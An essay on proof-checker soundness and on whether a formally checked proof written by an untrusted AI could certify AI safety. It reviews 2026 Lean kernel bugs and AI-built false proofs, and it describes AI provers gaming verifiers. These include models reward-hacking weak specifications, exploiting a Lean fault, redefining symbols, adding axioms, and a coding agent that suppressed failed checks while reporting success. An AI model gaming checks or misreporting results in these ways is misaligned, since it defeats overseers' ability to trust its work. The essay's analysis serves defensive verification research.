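A proof assistant has a large part that helps people find proofs and a small part, the kernel, that accepts or rejects them. The large part includes search routines called tactics, and people now often use a language model as well. These tools don't have to be reliable, because the finished proof spells out every step and the kernel checks each one independently.

John Harrison, who wrote the proof assistant HOL Light, describes two established designs for proof assistants in the slides *HOL Light*. In the de Bruijn approach, the assistant writes out the whole proof and a separate, simple program checks it. In the LCF approach, the kernel is the only part of the software that can create a theorem, so every tactic must go through it. Lean's kernel checks each theorem before adding it to the known results, and Lean can also export finished proofs for other programs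 to recheck.

A tiny proof shows what the kernel does. Let A be "the heating is on" and B be "the window is shut". We want to prove that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. In Lean, with ∧ for "and", this is:

theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := And.intro h.right h.left

The part before := states the theorem, and the part after it is the proof. The letter h stands for an assumed proof of A ∧ B. The kernel works out what each piece of the proof establishes:

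1. h proves A ∧ B, by assumption.
2. h.right proves B, because the right half of a proof of "P and Q" proves Q.
3. h.left proves A, for the same reason.
4. And.intro turns a proof of P and a proof of Q into a proof of P ∧ Q. Here it receives proofs of B and A, so the result proves B ∧ A.
5. B ∧ A is exactly what the theorem states, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If someone writes h.left before h.right, step 4 yields A ∧ B. The kernel compares this with B ∧ A and rejects the proof, although the theorem is true.

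Real kernels have harder tasks, such as calculating to check that 2 + 2 = 4 and checking new definitions, because a careless definition can introduce a contradiction. Many definitions in Lean list the ways to build an object. For example, a whole number is either 0 or the successor of a whole number. In more complicated cases, the object appears inside another structure, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel has intricate rules for these nested definitions.

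A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. People usually demonstrate one by proving a contradiction, from which any other statement follows.

### Everything else that has to work

The kernel is only part of the trusted base. An accepted proof means what it says only if all of these are right:

- the logic, whose rules and axioms must not lead to a contradiction
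- the kernel, which must apply those rules correctly
- the runtime, which manages memory for the kernel, and the library that does arithmetic with large numbers
- the compiler, the operating system and the hardware
- the software that translates between the text people read and the formulas inside the kernel
- the theorem's statement, its definitions and any axioms that the user has added.

In 2012 Schmalz asked on the mailing list of the proof assistant Isabelle how far users could rely on it, and noted that nothing stops a user from configuring Isabelle to read "False" as "True". Mark Adams, who later argued for independent audits of formal proofs, replied that Harrison had proved HOL Light's kernel consistent. Adams could still get HOL Light to accept a falsehood with about five lines of code, because Harrison's proof didn't cover the programming language around the kernel. Harrison had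 conceded in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* that he had no fully satisfactory answer for someone who doubts the compiler, the operating system or the hardware.

Ten AI agents wrote the compression program lean-zip in Lean, along with proofs about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!), Kiran Gopinathan describes setting Claude to attack the program in April 2026. Gopinathan first removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran lean-zip more than 105 million times on random and malformed inputs.

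It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which nobody had proved anything about. That part didn't check a file's stated size against its real size, so a 156-byte file that stated an absurd size could crash the program. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, where a program could write data past the end of a block of memory. This bug affected every version of Lean released until then.

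This is a good result for verification, since the proofs held wherever they applied. But the runtime bug was in software that every Lean program, including the kernel, depends on. The theorem is also weaker than it seems, because a program that copied its input without compressing it would satisfy it too.

### Searching for false proofs

Soundness bugs used to be rare. Mario Carneiro, a specialist in proof checkers, wrote in a preprint that nobody had reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, during its entire release history (quoted in Broekhoff 2025). The kernel may have had no such bugs, or few people may have looked for them.

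In 2026 Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for them systematically. The search produced seven proofs of a falsehood in Rocq. It found none in Lean's official kernel, but found some in independently written checkers for Lean. The kernel result was weaker evidence for Lean's reliability than it seemed at the time, because it showed only that this searcher had found nothing, and a better one was soon available.

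On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), only a malicious program running alongside the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had more direct ways to cheat. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from a possibly dishonest source.

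### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Three days later a much more serious bug came to light. The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove the conjecture for nearly a century.

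On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, whose earlier work on self-verifying software used the proof assistant HOL4, published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Kumar had produced it with the help of AI. The proof was invalid, but it had no visible gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

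skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes at length from an account of the episode by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. On 28 July Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour later and released it as version 4.32.2 the same day.

The bug was in how the kernel handled nested definitions. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler one before checking it, and the conversion could drop an unchecked part. Lean's ordinary input software does check that part, so a mathematician typing a normal definition would have seen an error. The bug mattered only if a program passed the definition directly to the kernel.

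Nanoda did check the missing part, but it had an unrelated bug. The false proof passed both checkers because the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted the piece that Lean's kernel never inspected. Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week, and the current version already fixed it. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both discoveries came at the same time because AI models had just become strong enough to make them.

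De Moura called this an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. He concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs. But he said people must keep both programs up to date. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) adds that the bug could get past comparator, and promises investment in more independent checkers and testing.

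The false proof didn't mislead people for long. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the cheat in it. Kumar had published it partly to promote a company that uses a different, verified proof checker.

### Eight bugs in a month

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could affect people who relied on comparator without a second kernel.

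Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found three more bugs using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes the repairs. One bug was in the kernel's record of earlier comparisons, and could make the result of a comparison depend on which ones came before it. Another was a missing check on whether an expression stands for a statement, which nanoda also lacked. The third was in the runtime, like the lean-zip bug, but this one was a memory management fault that could lead the kernel to accept a contradiction. The developers also replaced an old version of GMP, the library Lean uses for large numbers, because bugs in it could cause wrong results in rare cases.

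That makes eight soundness bugs between 22 July and 21 August. People had become better at finding such bugs; the kernel had not become worse, since Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that the much older version 4.28.0 also accepts the Collatz trick. Nobody knows how many such bugs remain despite the repairs.

The three bugs from OpenAI all required a deliberately constructed input. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) therefore treats them as a danger to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, not to those who check only their own work. This is reassuring for mathematicians, but less so for anyone checking a safety proof written by the AI that the proof is about.

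### Two checkers and one adversary

Suppose an honest mistake has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past a checker. If a second checker is equally good and its faults are unrelated, the chance of getting past both is one in a million, and a third such checker reduces it to one in a billion. This is a strong reason to recheck proofs by honest authors.

An adversary looks for a faulty proof that every checker accepts, and needs only one. If it takes a month to find a usable bug in each checker, fooling two of them takes about two months, plus the time needed to fit both bugs into one proof. A second checker may therefore only double the work of a deliberate attack, even though it divides the risk of accidents by a thousand.

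The Collatz file combined two bugs in this way. Combining bugs isn't always possible, because each checker examines the whole proof and may reject the part meant to exploit the other's bug. Each added checker probably makes this harder. But checkers can also share a bug, as Lean's kernel and nanoda did in August, and then the adversary needs to find only one. De Moura is right that the Collatz proof needed two separate bugs, but not every false proof does.

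The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that tests proof checkers for Lean. Breitner (2026) reported in February that it had five checkers, three of them complete. By late November it listed 36, written in languages from Rust to COBOL. The site runs them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Lean's official checker, version 4.35.0, gets all of these right. Nine of the 36 accept at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepts six. The Collatz trick is now one of the tests, and one checker still accepts it.

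These tests stop old bugs from returning unnoticed, but a perfect score shows only that a checker resists known attacks. The 36 checkers are also far from independent. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental checker built by modifying nanoda. Lean4lean, a well-known checker written in Lean itself, shared the Collatz bug with the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives from that kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

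AI agents now write checkers too. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes one such program as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the program accepts two of the invalid proofs. If one AI model wrote several checkers, they might well share the same mistakes. An adversary with access to that model could look for mistakes it tends to make.

### Isolating the proof

A Lean file is also a program, and it can change how Lean interprets the text that follows. A dishonest file could therefore show readers one theorem and prove another, without any bug in the kernel. Comparator is meant to prevent this. Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, asked its developer, Henrik Böving of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, how it works. The main steps are:

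1. Someone trustworthy writes a file that contains the theorem's statement and the definitions it needs, but no proof.
2. Comparator compiles the untrusted proof in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the file's code can do to the rest of the computer.
3. A separate process exports the result as plain data, so that none of the file's code runs during the later steps.
4. Comparator confirms that the statement and everything it depends on exactly match the trusted file, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
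5. One or more kernels check the exported proof.

The comparison and the call to the kernel take only 176 lines of code. Böving said that checking a recent proof of one of Paul Erdős's problems took about 20 seconds, including rechecking the mathematical library it used.

Comparator removes many ways to cheat, but it relies on the kernels in step 5. It also can't check whether the trusted file states the right theorem. Rute expected many such files to contain mistakes, and Böving warned that letting an AI generate them would be an easy trap to fall into. For a proof of friendliness, this file would have to contain the definition of harm.

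### Smaller kernels and verified ones

One remedy is to put less into the kernel. Adams estimated in Schmalz's discussion that HOL Light's had about 500 lines, whereas most similar systems needed a few thousand. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, gave a blog post about the Collatz episode the title *Why is it all in the kernel?*

Lean's nested definitions are a good candidate for removal. Breitner's new checker, lean-inductive-models, translates complicated definitions into simpler ones and then checks the translation. This check should catch any mistakes in the translation, so the translating code doesn't have to be correct. The checker caught both of the false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from the bug in the record of comparisons. On the Arena it gets every test right and takes only slightly longer than the official kernel to check Mathlib. These results are encouraging, but few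 people have had time to attack the checker.

A more ambitious remedy is to prove that the checker is sound. Milawa, which lets users replace its checker once they have proved the replacement safe, runs on a runtime that researchers verified in HOL4. Candle, which Kumar helped to develop, is a version of HOL Light that has been proved sound down to the machine code. If a kernel leaves out a necessary check, as Lean's did in July, the attempt to prove it sound should fail at the missing check.

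These proofs still have a trusted base. They assume that the hardware behaves as its model predicts and, because of Gödel's second theorem, they need stronger mathematical assumptions than the logic they verify. They also rely on the proof assistant that checked them, which was HOL4 in Candle's case. Relying on HOL4 is less worrying than it sounds, because the people who wrote the proof weren't trying to fool it, so a bug could only have helped them by accident.

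Lean has no such guarantee yet. *Lean4Lean* (2026), a talk given in January, said that the theory behind Lean was not fully understood and that nobody had formalised the proof of its soundness. Carneiro and others are verifying lean4lean piece by piece, and the work has exposed one soundness bug. Nested definitions are among the last parts left to verify, so they had not yet reached the area where the Collatz bug was.

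Anyone who wants the strongest guarantee available today could ask an AI to write its proof for Candle instead of Lean. They would lose Mathlib and most other recent work in Lean, because Candle uses a different logic. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a proof whose failure could be catastrophic.

### Has a soundness bug ever spoilt anything?

In reply to Schmalz, Paulson wrote, "I have never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs". He had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. He still thought soundness was vital, but wanted users to understand that soundness doesn't excuse them from knowing what they are doing.

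Mario Carneiro (2018), in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, quotes a message in which Paulson recalled that a devious user of Isabelle could once sneak in a circular definition and prove that 1 = 0. Paulson thought it naive to assume that no such bugs remained. After the Collatz episode he declined to gloat, and wrote that for all he knew somebody would discover a monstrous new bug in Isabelle the next day.

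The events of 2026 fit Paulson's original observation surprisingly well. Kumar and OpenAI's researchers built their false proofs to expose bugs, and no known honest work has turned out to depend on one. Mathlib is fairly direct evidence of this, because the repaired kernel still accepts it. One of the two bugs in lean-zip was in code that nobody had tried to verify, which is closer to the failures Paulson had in mind.

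But his observation was about people who wanted their proofs to be right. Such people rarely stumble on a soundness bug, and if they do, they usually notice that something is wrong. Adams made this objection in the same discussion. He expected that companies would one day outsource proofs, and that commercial pressure would tempt some contractors to exploit soundness bugs. He compared people who were unconcerned about this to those who dismissed the risk of attacks on computers in the 1970s and 1980s. The false proofs of 2026 show that Adams was right about what a determined author could do, although so far the authors have been testers, not cheats.

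*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas, on whether a flawed AI-written Lean proof will pass comparator within a year and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Max, who has a background in computer security, expects that one will. He points out that AIs trained on accepted proofs have an incentive to cheat, and that nobody can guarantee security.

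Thomas, who writes and reviews software for Mathlib, expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will catch them in time. They can examine an exported proof in many ways without running any of its code, and other tools often flag a trick that gets past the kernel. For example, Lean immediately rejected the bad definition from the Collatz file when someone wrote it out as ordinary Lean text.

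Thomas's main worry is size. People can read a short file closely, but an AI can produce 100 million lines, and a few bad ones would be much harder to find. The Collatz file was easy to expose partly because everybody had reason to suspect it. A proof that an AI is friendly might run to millions of lines, and readers might be less suspicious of it because they want it to be true.

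## Can a proof be trusted when an untrusted AI wrote it?

Paul Christiano argued in 2010 that people could use a proof of friendliness even if a hostile superintelligence had written it, because they could check the proof, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Finding a proof may mean searching through an astronomical number of candidates, but a checker has to read only one.

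### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2010

Yudkowsky objected in the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* that proofs that preserve an AI's good intentions through many rewrites would not work for a finished mind from a hostile source. He also thought people were very unlikely ever to need Christiano's plan, because they would have to be able to build a hostile superintelligence and prove its designs friendly, but not be able to build a friendly AI themselves.

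Christiano replied that people were very unlikely to build a friendly AI before they could build a hostile one. He wrote that perhaps "we can both be right concurrently, and then we are in trouble".

He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof. People would need only a formal language that could express friendliness and in which a superhuman mind could find a proof, even if they didn't know how to prove a design friendly themselves. But he conceded that devising such a language might be just as hard as the original problem, because even stating friendliness formally is extremely difficult.

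Another participant pointed to a compromise Christiano had suggested. Any theory of friendliness should provide a test that works for some programs, even if it can't judge all of them. Under Yudkowsky's theory, the hostile AI would have to start from a program X that people already knew was friendly, then present a series of rewrites leading from X to the new design, with a proof that each rewrite preserved the goals. This largely answers Yudkowsky's first objection, because the new design would have a trusted ancestor. But people would still have to build X themselves, and they would need an exact definition of what it means to preserve its goals.

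### When the author doesn't matter

Tegmark and Omohundro make a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that people can validate a safety proof whatever the goals of the AI that wrote it, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. The program that checks the proof can also be very simple. They point out that Metamath, a minimal language for formal proofs, has a checker of only 300 lines.

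The claim is correct under three conditions. Let *s* be the statement to prove and *p* the proof that the AI submits.

- People have fixed *s*, including all its definitions and assumptions, and the AI can't change them.
- The checker is sound, so if it accepts *p* as a proof of *s*, then *s* is true. This has to hold for every *p* that anyone could write, not only for the proofs that honest authors tend to write.
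- The statement covers everything that matters, so if *s* is true, the AI is safe to use.

If all three conditions hold and the checker accepts *p*, the AI is safe. None of the conditions involves the author's intentions, so a proof by a hostile AI is as good as one by a friendly AI.

A recent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem comes close to meeting all three. In August 2026, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. Claude's agents also wrote the statements of about 29,500 intermediate theorems, and some of their early attempts were false. Nobody has to trust those statements, because a false one can't be proved unless the checker is faulty. Only the final statement and the definitions it relies on have to be right. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*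 reports that a comparison program matched the final statement to the one in Mathlib, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Friendliness can't be stated in one line, so people would need help specifying it. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specification, with an AGI helping them make sure that it includes every desirable property. But an untrusted AGI could deliberately fail to point out a missing property. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that the verifier should check the answer while people check the question, and suspects that people may not be able to outsource deciding what to ask.

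### What the author can still influence

If an AI can redefine the symbols in a requirement, it can write a valid proof for a program that doesn't do what the requirement was meant to ensure. *Vero (2026)*, a benchmark in which AI agents build verified software, describes a trick in which the agent supplies its own empty definition of the symbol ≤. The agent can then prove any requirement that uses the symbol, whatever the program does. Under such a definition, a thermostat that heated the room to 200 degrees would satisfy "temperature ≤ 74".

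A program can also answer the wrong question by accident. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a solver called Sundance that ignored some of the commands in its input and so produced a proof about a different problem. Philipp's formally verified checker accepted the proof because it was valid for that other problem. A checker therefore has to read the original problem itself instead of relying on the solver's version.

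Fixing the theorem statement in advance helps only if the statement is right. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found arguably erroneous reference specifications in 80 of the 161 Lean problems in the CLEVER benchmark, all of which the benchmark's makers had accepted. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 Lean problems, including several versions of the same collections. In 398 cases, a computer could certify an error, such as a false theorem or contradictory assumptions. These were honest mistakes about school and university mathematics, which is much easier to state than friendliness.

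An AI that writes a proof can also add axioms. If it adds the axiom "this program is safe", the proof takes one line. Philipp cites a research system in which a model learned to pass its verifier's checks by adding a false assumption. Philipp also cites an industrial report of a coding agent that used an assumption to suppress failed checks and still reported success.

Comparator, the tool for checking untrusted Lean proofs, guards against this by accepting only permitted axioms. *Vero* does the same, and its grader rejected 368 results for using other axioms. Many came from tasks with large finite domains, so the agents may have been taking shortcuts through long calculations rather than trying to cheat. A fixed list of axioms works well for mathematics and ordinary software. But a safety proof about the physical world also needs assumptions about that world, which have no standard list.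 An AI that helps write them could include one that is consistent but false.

Even if the statement is true and the proof is valid, the author still chooses which design to offer. Suppose the specification requires only that the temperature never exceed 74. One program keeps the room at 73, another keeps it near freezing, and a third keeps it at 73 until next January and then turns off the heating. All three satisfy the specification. An honest engineer would offer the first, but a hostile AI could offer the third with a valid proof.

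Philipp found such a gap in the specification of a proof checker. The specification requires that whatever the checker accepts is correct, but it doesn't require the checker to accept every correct proof. A checker that secretly rejected some valid proofs would therefore still satisfy it. Philipp didn't build such a checker, but the argument follows from the wording of the theorem. Only a person reviewing the specification could close the gap.

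Christiano noted in 2010 that when a problem has several solutions, the AI can influence people through the one it picks. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, he proposed a way to remove this influence, but withdrew it after readers showed that it didn't work. The AI has no such choice if the specification allows only one answer, as when a program has to sort a list of numbers. But many different designs could satisfy a specification of friendliness, so the AI would have a great deal of choice.

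### When training rewards the flaw

An AI can exploit a weak statement or a faulty checker without being hostile. Developers often train proof-writing models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If the model is rewarded when the checker accepts a proof, training reinforces whatever the checker accepts, including proofs that exploit these weaknesses.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan trained a model to write programs in the language Dafny that satisfy given specifications. On held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Tan inspected the model's answers to five of these tasks. In one, the specification required only that the result be zero or more, so the model wrote a program that always returned 0. In another, the specification contained a function that calculated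 the answer, and the model's program just called that function.

The verifier correctly accepted both programs, since they satisfied their specifications. Tan then used a language model to select tasks whose specifications were faithful and didn't give away the answer or make the task trivial. Of 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed. When a new training run used only these tasks, the average reward on held-out tasks never exceeded 24.7%. The selection also removed easy tasks, so the difference between the runs doesn't show how much of the original gain came from weak specifications.

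Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on a fault in older versions of Lean. Lean has a search command that suggests the next step to a person writing a proof. In those versions, a proof that still contained this command could appear to succeed even though no finished theorem had reached the kernel.

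*LeanTree (2025)* suggests that reinforcement learning may have taught a smaller version of the model to use the fault. That would help explain why the smaller version beat one almost a hundred times its size on some problems. Nobody has shown that the model knew it was cheating. *Prover Agent (2025)* notes that the second version of DeepSeek's paper reports corrected scores, with the fault fixed.

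In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a post on the Lean discussion forum, GasStationManager (2025) concluded more broadly from this that such training gives models an incentive to break the checker, and that nobody is warned when one succeeds. GasStationManager suggested planting statements known to be false among the training problems, so that an accepted proof of one would set off an alarm. But if developers discarded every model that set off the alarm, they might be left with models that had learned to avoid the planted statements.

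Jason Rute, who later wrote about comparator, was more optimistic. He argued that developers could limit the code people have to trust to a small, heavily inspected core, and back it up with independent checkers and a formally verified kernel. Comparator now does part of this, though the kernel bugs of 2026 show that inspection had missed a lot.

GasStationManager also tried using language models as a second opinion. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both noticed the unfinished step in one of DeepSeek's faulty proofs. But they also called a valid proof invalid because they couldn't follow a dense series of commands in it. Their objections are a good reason to look more closely at a proof, but proofs they approve should still go through a checker.

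### A system that trusts neither the AI nor the solver

Philipp built a verification system assuming that its AI agents might make mistakes or try to cheat. The agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. People decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which the agents then weren't allowed to change. The system relies on solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical problems. When a solver reports that a problem has no solution, the system ignores the answer unless a formally verified checker accepts the certificate that comes with it.

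Philipp tested the system by planting defects in it. The verified checker rejected all five false certificates, and the tool that checks how programs are translated into logical problems caught all 39 errors aimed at it. The ordinary code around them let through 14 of the 17 defects that targeted the rules for protecting specifications, finding hidden assumptions, running meaningful tests and reporting results. In one of those 14 cases, the checker correctly rejected a proof, but altered output code could still print that the proof was verified.

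Philipp repaired the gaps, and the system then caught all 17 attacks. As Philipp points out, this shows only that the repairs stop those attacks. An agent could still get around some of the protections, because they run under the same user account as it does. A better arrangement would keep the statement, the checker and the display of the result on a machine the AI can't reach.

### Proofs by questioning

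An author can also convince a checker by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose an AI says two cards have slightly different colours, but they look identical to you. You toss a coin out of its sight to decide whether to swap the cards, then ask whether you swapped them. The AI can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. An AI that is guessing has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

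Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues use the idea to define "self-proving" models, which give an answer and then prove to a verifier that it is right. Let F(x) be the correct answer to question *x*, and let V be the verifier, an efficient program that can make random choices. Two conditions must hold:

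- *Completeness:* some honest prover always convinces V of the correct answer F(x).
- *Soundness:* for every prover P, every question x and every wrong answer y, Pr( V accepts y ) ≤ s.

The number *s* is the soundness error. The bound holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how V works. This is because the probability comes from V's random choices, such as the hidden coin tosses, and not from a guess about what mistakes the prover will make.

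Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to calculate the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and a short proof is that 6 divides both numbers and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 must also divide this difference, so it can't be larger than 6. A verifier can check this with a few multiplications, and no AI can write a similar proof for a wrong answer.

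The soundness error limits how often V accepts a wrong answer, not how often an accepted answer is wrong. If a hostile AI gives only wrong answers, V will rarely accept one, but every answer V accepts will be wrong. The AI may also try repeatedly. The verifiers in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) have a soundness error below 2^−23, or about one in eight million. At that rate, a million independent attempts would have up to an 11% chance of at least one success. More questioning solves this problem with little extra work. In the card example, another 20 rounds would make a false claim a million times less likely to succeed.

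Efficiency need not be an obstacle either. *How to Avoid Debate (2026)* proposes interactive proofs for AI safety in which the honest prover needs only moderate computation and the verifier needs far less. The guarantee still holds against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

But whoever writes V needs an exact definition of F(x). Every mathematician agrees on what a greatest common divisor is, but nobody has defined exactly which designs would be good for people, so nobody can write a program that is certain to reject every wrong answer to that question.

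A person could take the verifier's place and judge the answers without a formal definition, but the guarantee would no longer apply. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof (2026)* points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, whereas people make mistakes. A language model isn't a safe substitute for the person. *Trust but Verify (2026)* warns that a model may miss a flawed argument when the subject is near the limit of its ability, which is where people would most want help with a superintelligence.

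### Answers that carry a proof

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose a similar scheme for everyday decisions, which they call proof-carrying output. A named authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate. The AI receives signed input *x*, gives an answer *y*, and attaches a formal proof that

φ(x, y) = 1

This means the answer complies with the rule. For example, a tax office could publish its rules in this form. An AI could then calculate a person's tax from signed documents and prove that the amount follows from the rules and the documents. The taxpayer would check the proof with independent software before using the answer.

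The taxpayer would also record a cryptographic commitment in a ledger that nobody can alter. The commitment would cover the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checker. These details would stay private until an audit, but the taxpayer couldn't later deny having relied on them. Avni and colleagues built working examples for taxes, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations.

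They explicitly exclude the correctness of the specification, the authenticity of the input and free-form text. If the tax office leaves a deduction out of the specification, the AI can give a valid proof of the wrong amount. The scheme suits taxes because a legislature can decide what someone owes and a court can correct mistakes later. No authority can settle what counts as friendly by publishing a rule, and an audit is little use if the AI has already done irreversible harm.

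### Honest mistakes and deliberate searches

An honest author may stumble on a flaw in a checker or a gap in a statement, but an author who profits from flaws keeps looking. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 happens to exploit some flaw. Someone who submits a single honest proof has a 0.001% chance of doing so. Tan's first training run made about 200,000 calls to the verifier. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would exploit the flaw is

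1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^200,000 ≈ 86%

Training would then reward that attempt and make similar ones more common. A model trained on the checker's verdicts could therefore come to rely on a flaw too rare to matter to an honest author, even without any intent to deceive.

A capable adversary can read the checker's code, work out what the specification leaves out, and deliberately build a design that exploits the gap. Philipp's experience suggests that an author's own tests offer little protection. In several cases, the tests agents wrote for their own work passed despite serious errors that only independent checks exposed.

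A dishonest author would have more places to look for flaws in a proof of friendliness than in the Fermat proof. People had already settled what was to be proved in the Fermat case, so the author would have had to find a fault in Lean or in the software that checked the result. In a proof of friendliness, the author could also look for gaps in the definition of harm and in the description of the world.

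## How much confidence would a checked proof of friendliness justify?

A proof that an AI is friendly can pass its checker and still be wrong about the AI. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this kind of doubt matters, using reports on rare catastrophes. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Writing "safe" for "no catastrophe" and a vertical bar for "given that", their formula becomes:

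P(safe) = P(sound) · P(safe | sound) + P(unsound) · P(safe | unsound)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so a better calculation that lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

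A one-in-a-thousand chance of error may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

Their main example is particle colliders. Before an American collider started up, physicists considered whether it might produce a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. It did contain an error, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, and nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Max Tegmark, who later called for provably safe AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been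 running for five years. The new estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the risk of a black-hole disaster at a later collider below 10^-40. It also cites the physicist Lisa Randall, who remarked in another context that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if the uncertainty in its assumptions is much larger than the predicted risk.

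Ord and colleagues accept that their argument may also be wrong. But even if there is a 90% chance that people should take such reports at face value, the risk in the first example is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into its background theory, its model of the situation and its calculations. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left an important reaction out of their model, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. A formal proof would not have helped them, because it protects mainly against mistakes in calculation. A proof of friendliness also needs a specification of what counts as friendly, whereas safety reports on particle colliders hardly needed a specification because everybody agrees on what it means to destroy the Earth.

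### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a checked proof of friendliness depends on four links, which hold with these probabilities:

- The specification captures what people want: 0.7.
- The model matches the machine and the world: 0.8.
- The checker accepted the proof because it is valid: 0.999.
- The hardware works as assumed: 0.9999.

These numbers are invented, and 0.7 is probably generous for a specification of friendliness. Each is the chance that the link holds if the ones above it do. The chance that all four hold is

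0.7 × 0.8 × 0.999 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.56

A perfect checker would raise the overall probability only from 0.5594 to 0.5599. Raising the probability that the specification is right from 0.7 to 0.8 would increase the overall probability to 0.64, a gain more than a hundred times as large.

The AI may also be safe although a link has failed. For instance, the specification may leave out a danger that this AI never causes. If an AI with a failed link has a 50% chance of being safe anyway, the formula gives

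0.56 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.78

The remaining risk is 22%. It would be practically the same if the theorem limited the probability of harm to one in a million instead of ruling harm out.

Let *s* be the chance that the AI is safe if a link has failed. The risk is then 0.44 × (1 − s). If people would also have given the AI a chance *s* of being safe without any proof, the proof cuts the risk by 56%, whatever *s* is, which is a large improvement but far from a guarantee. With *s* at 50%, the specification and the model would each need a slightly over 99% chance of being right to reduce the risk to 1%.

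### When the checker is the weak link

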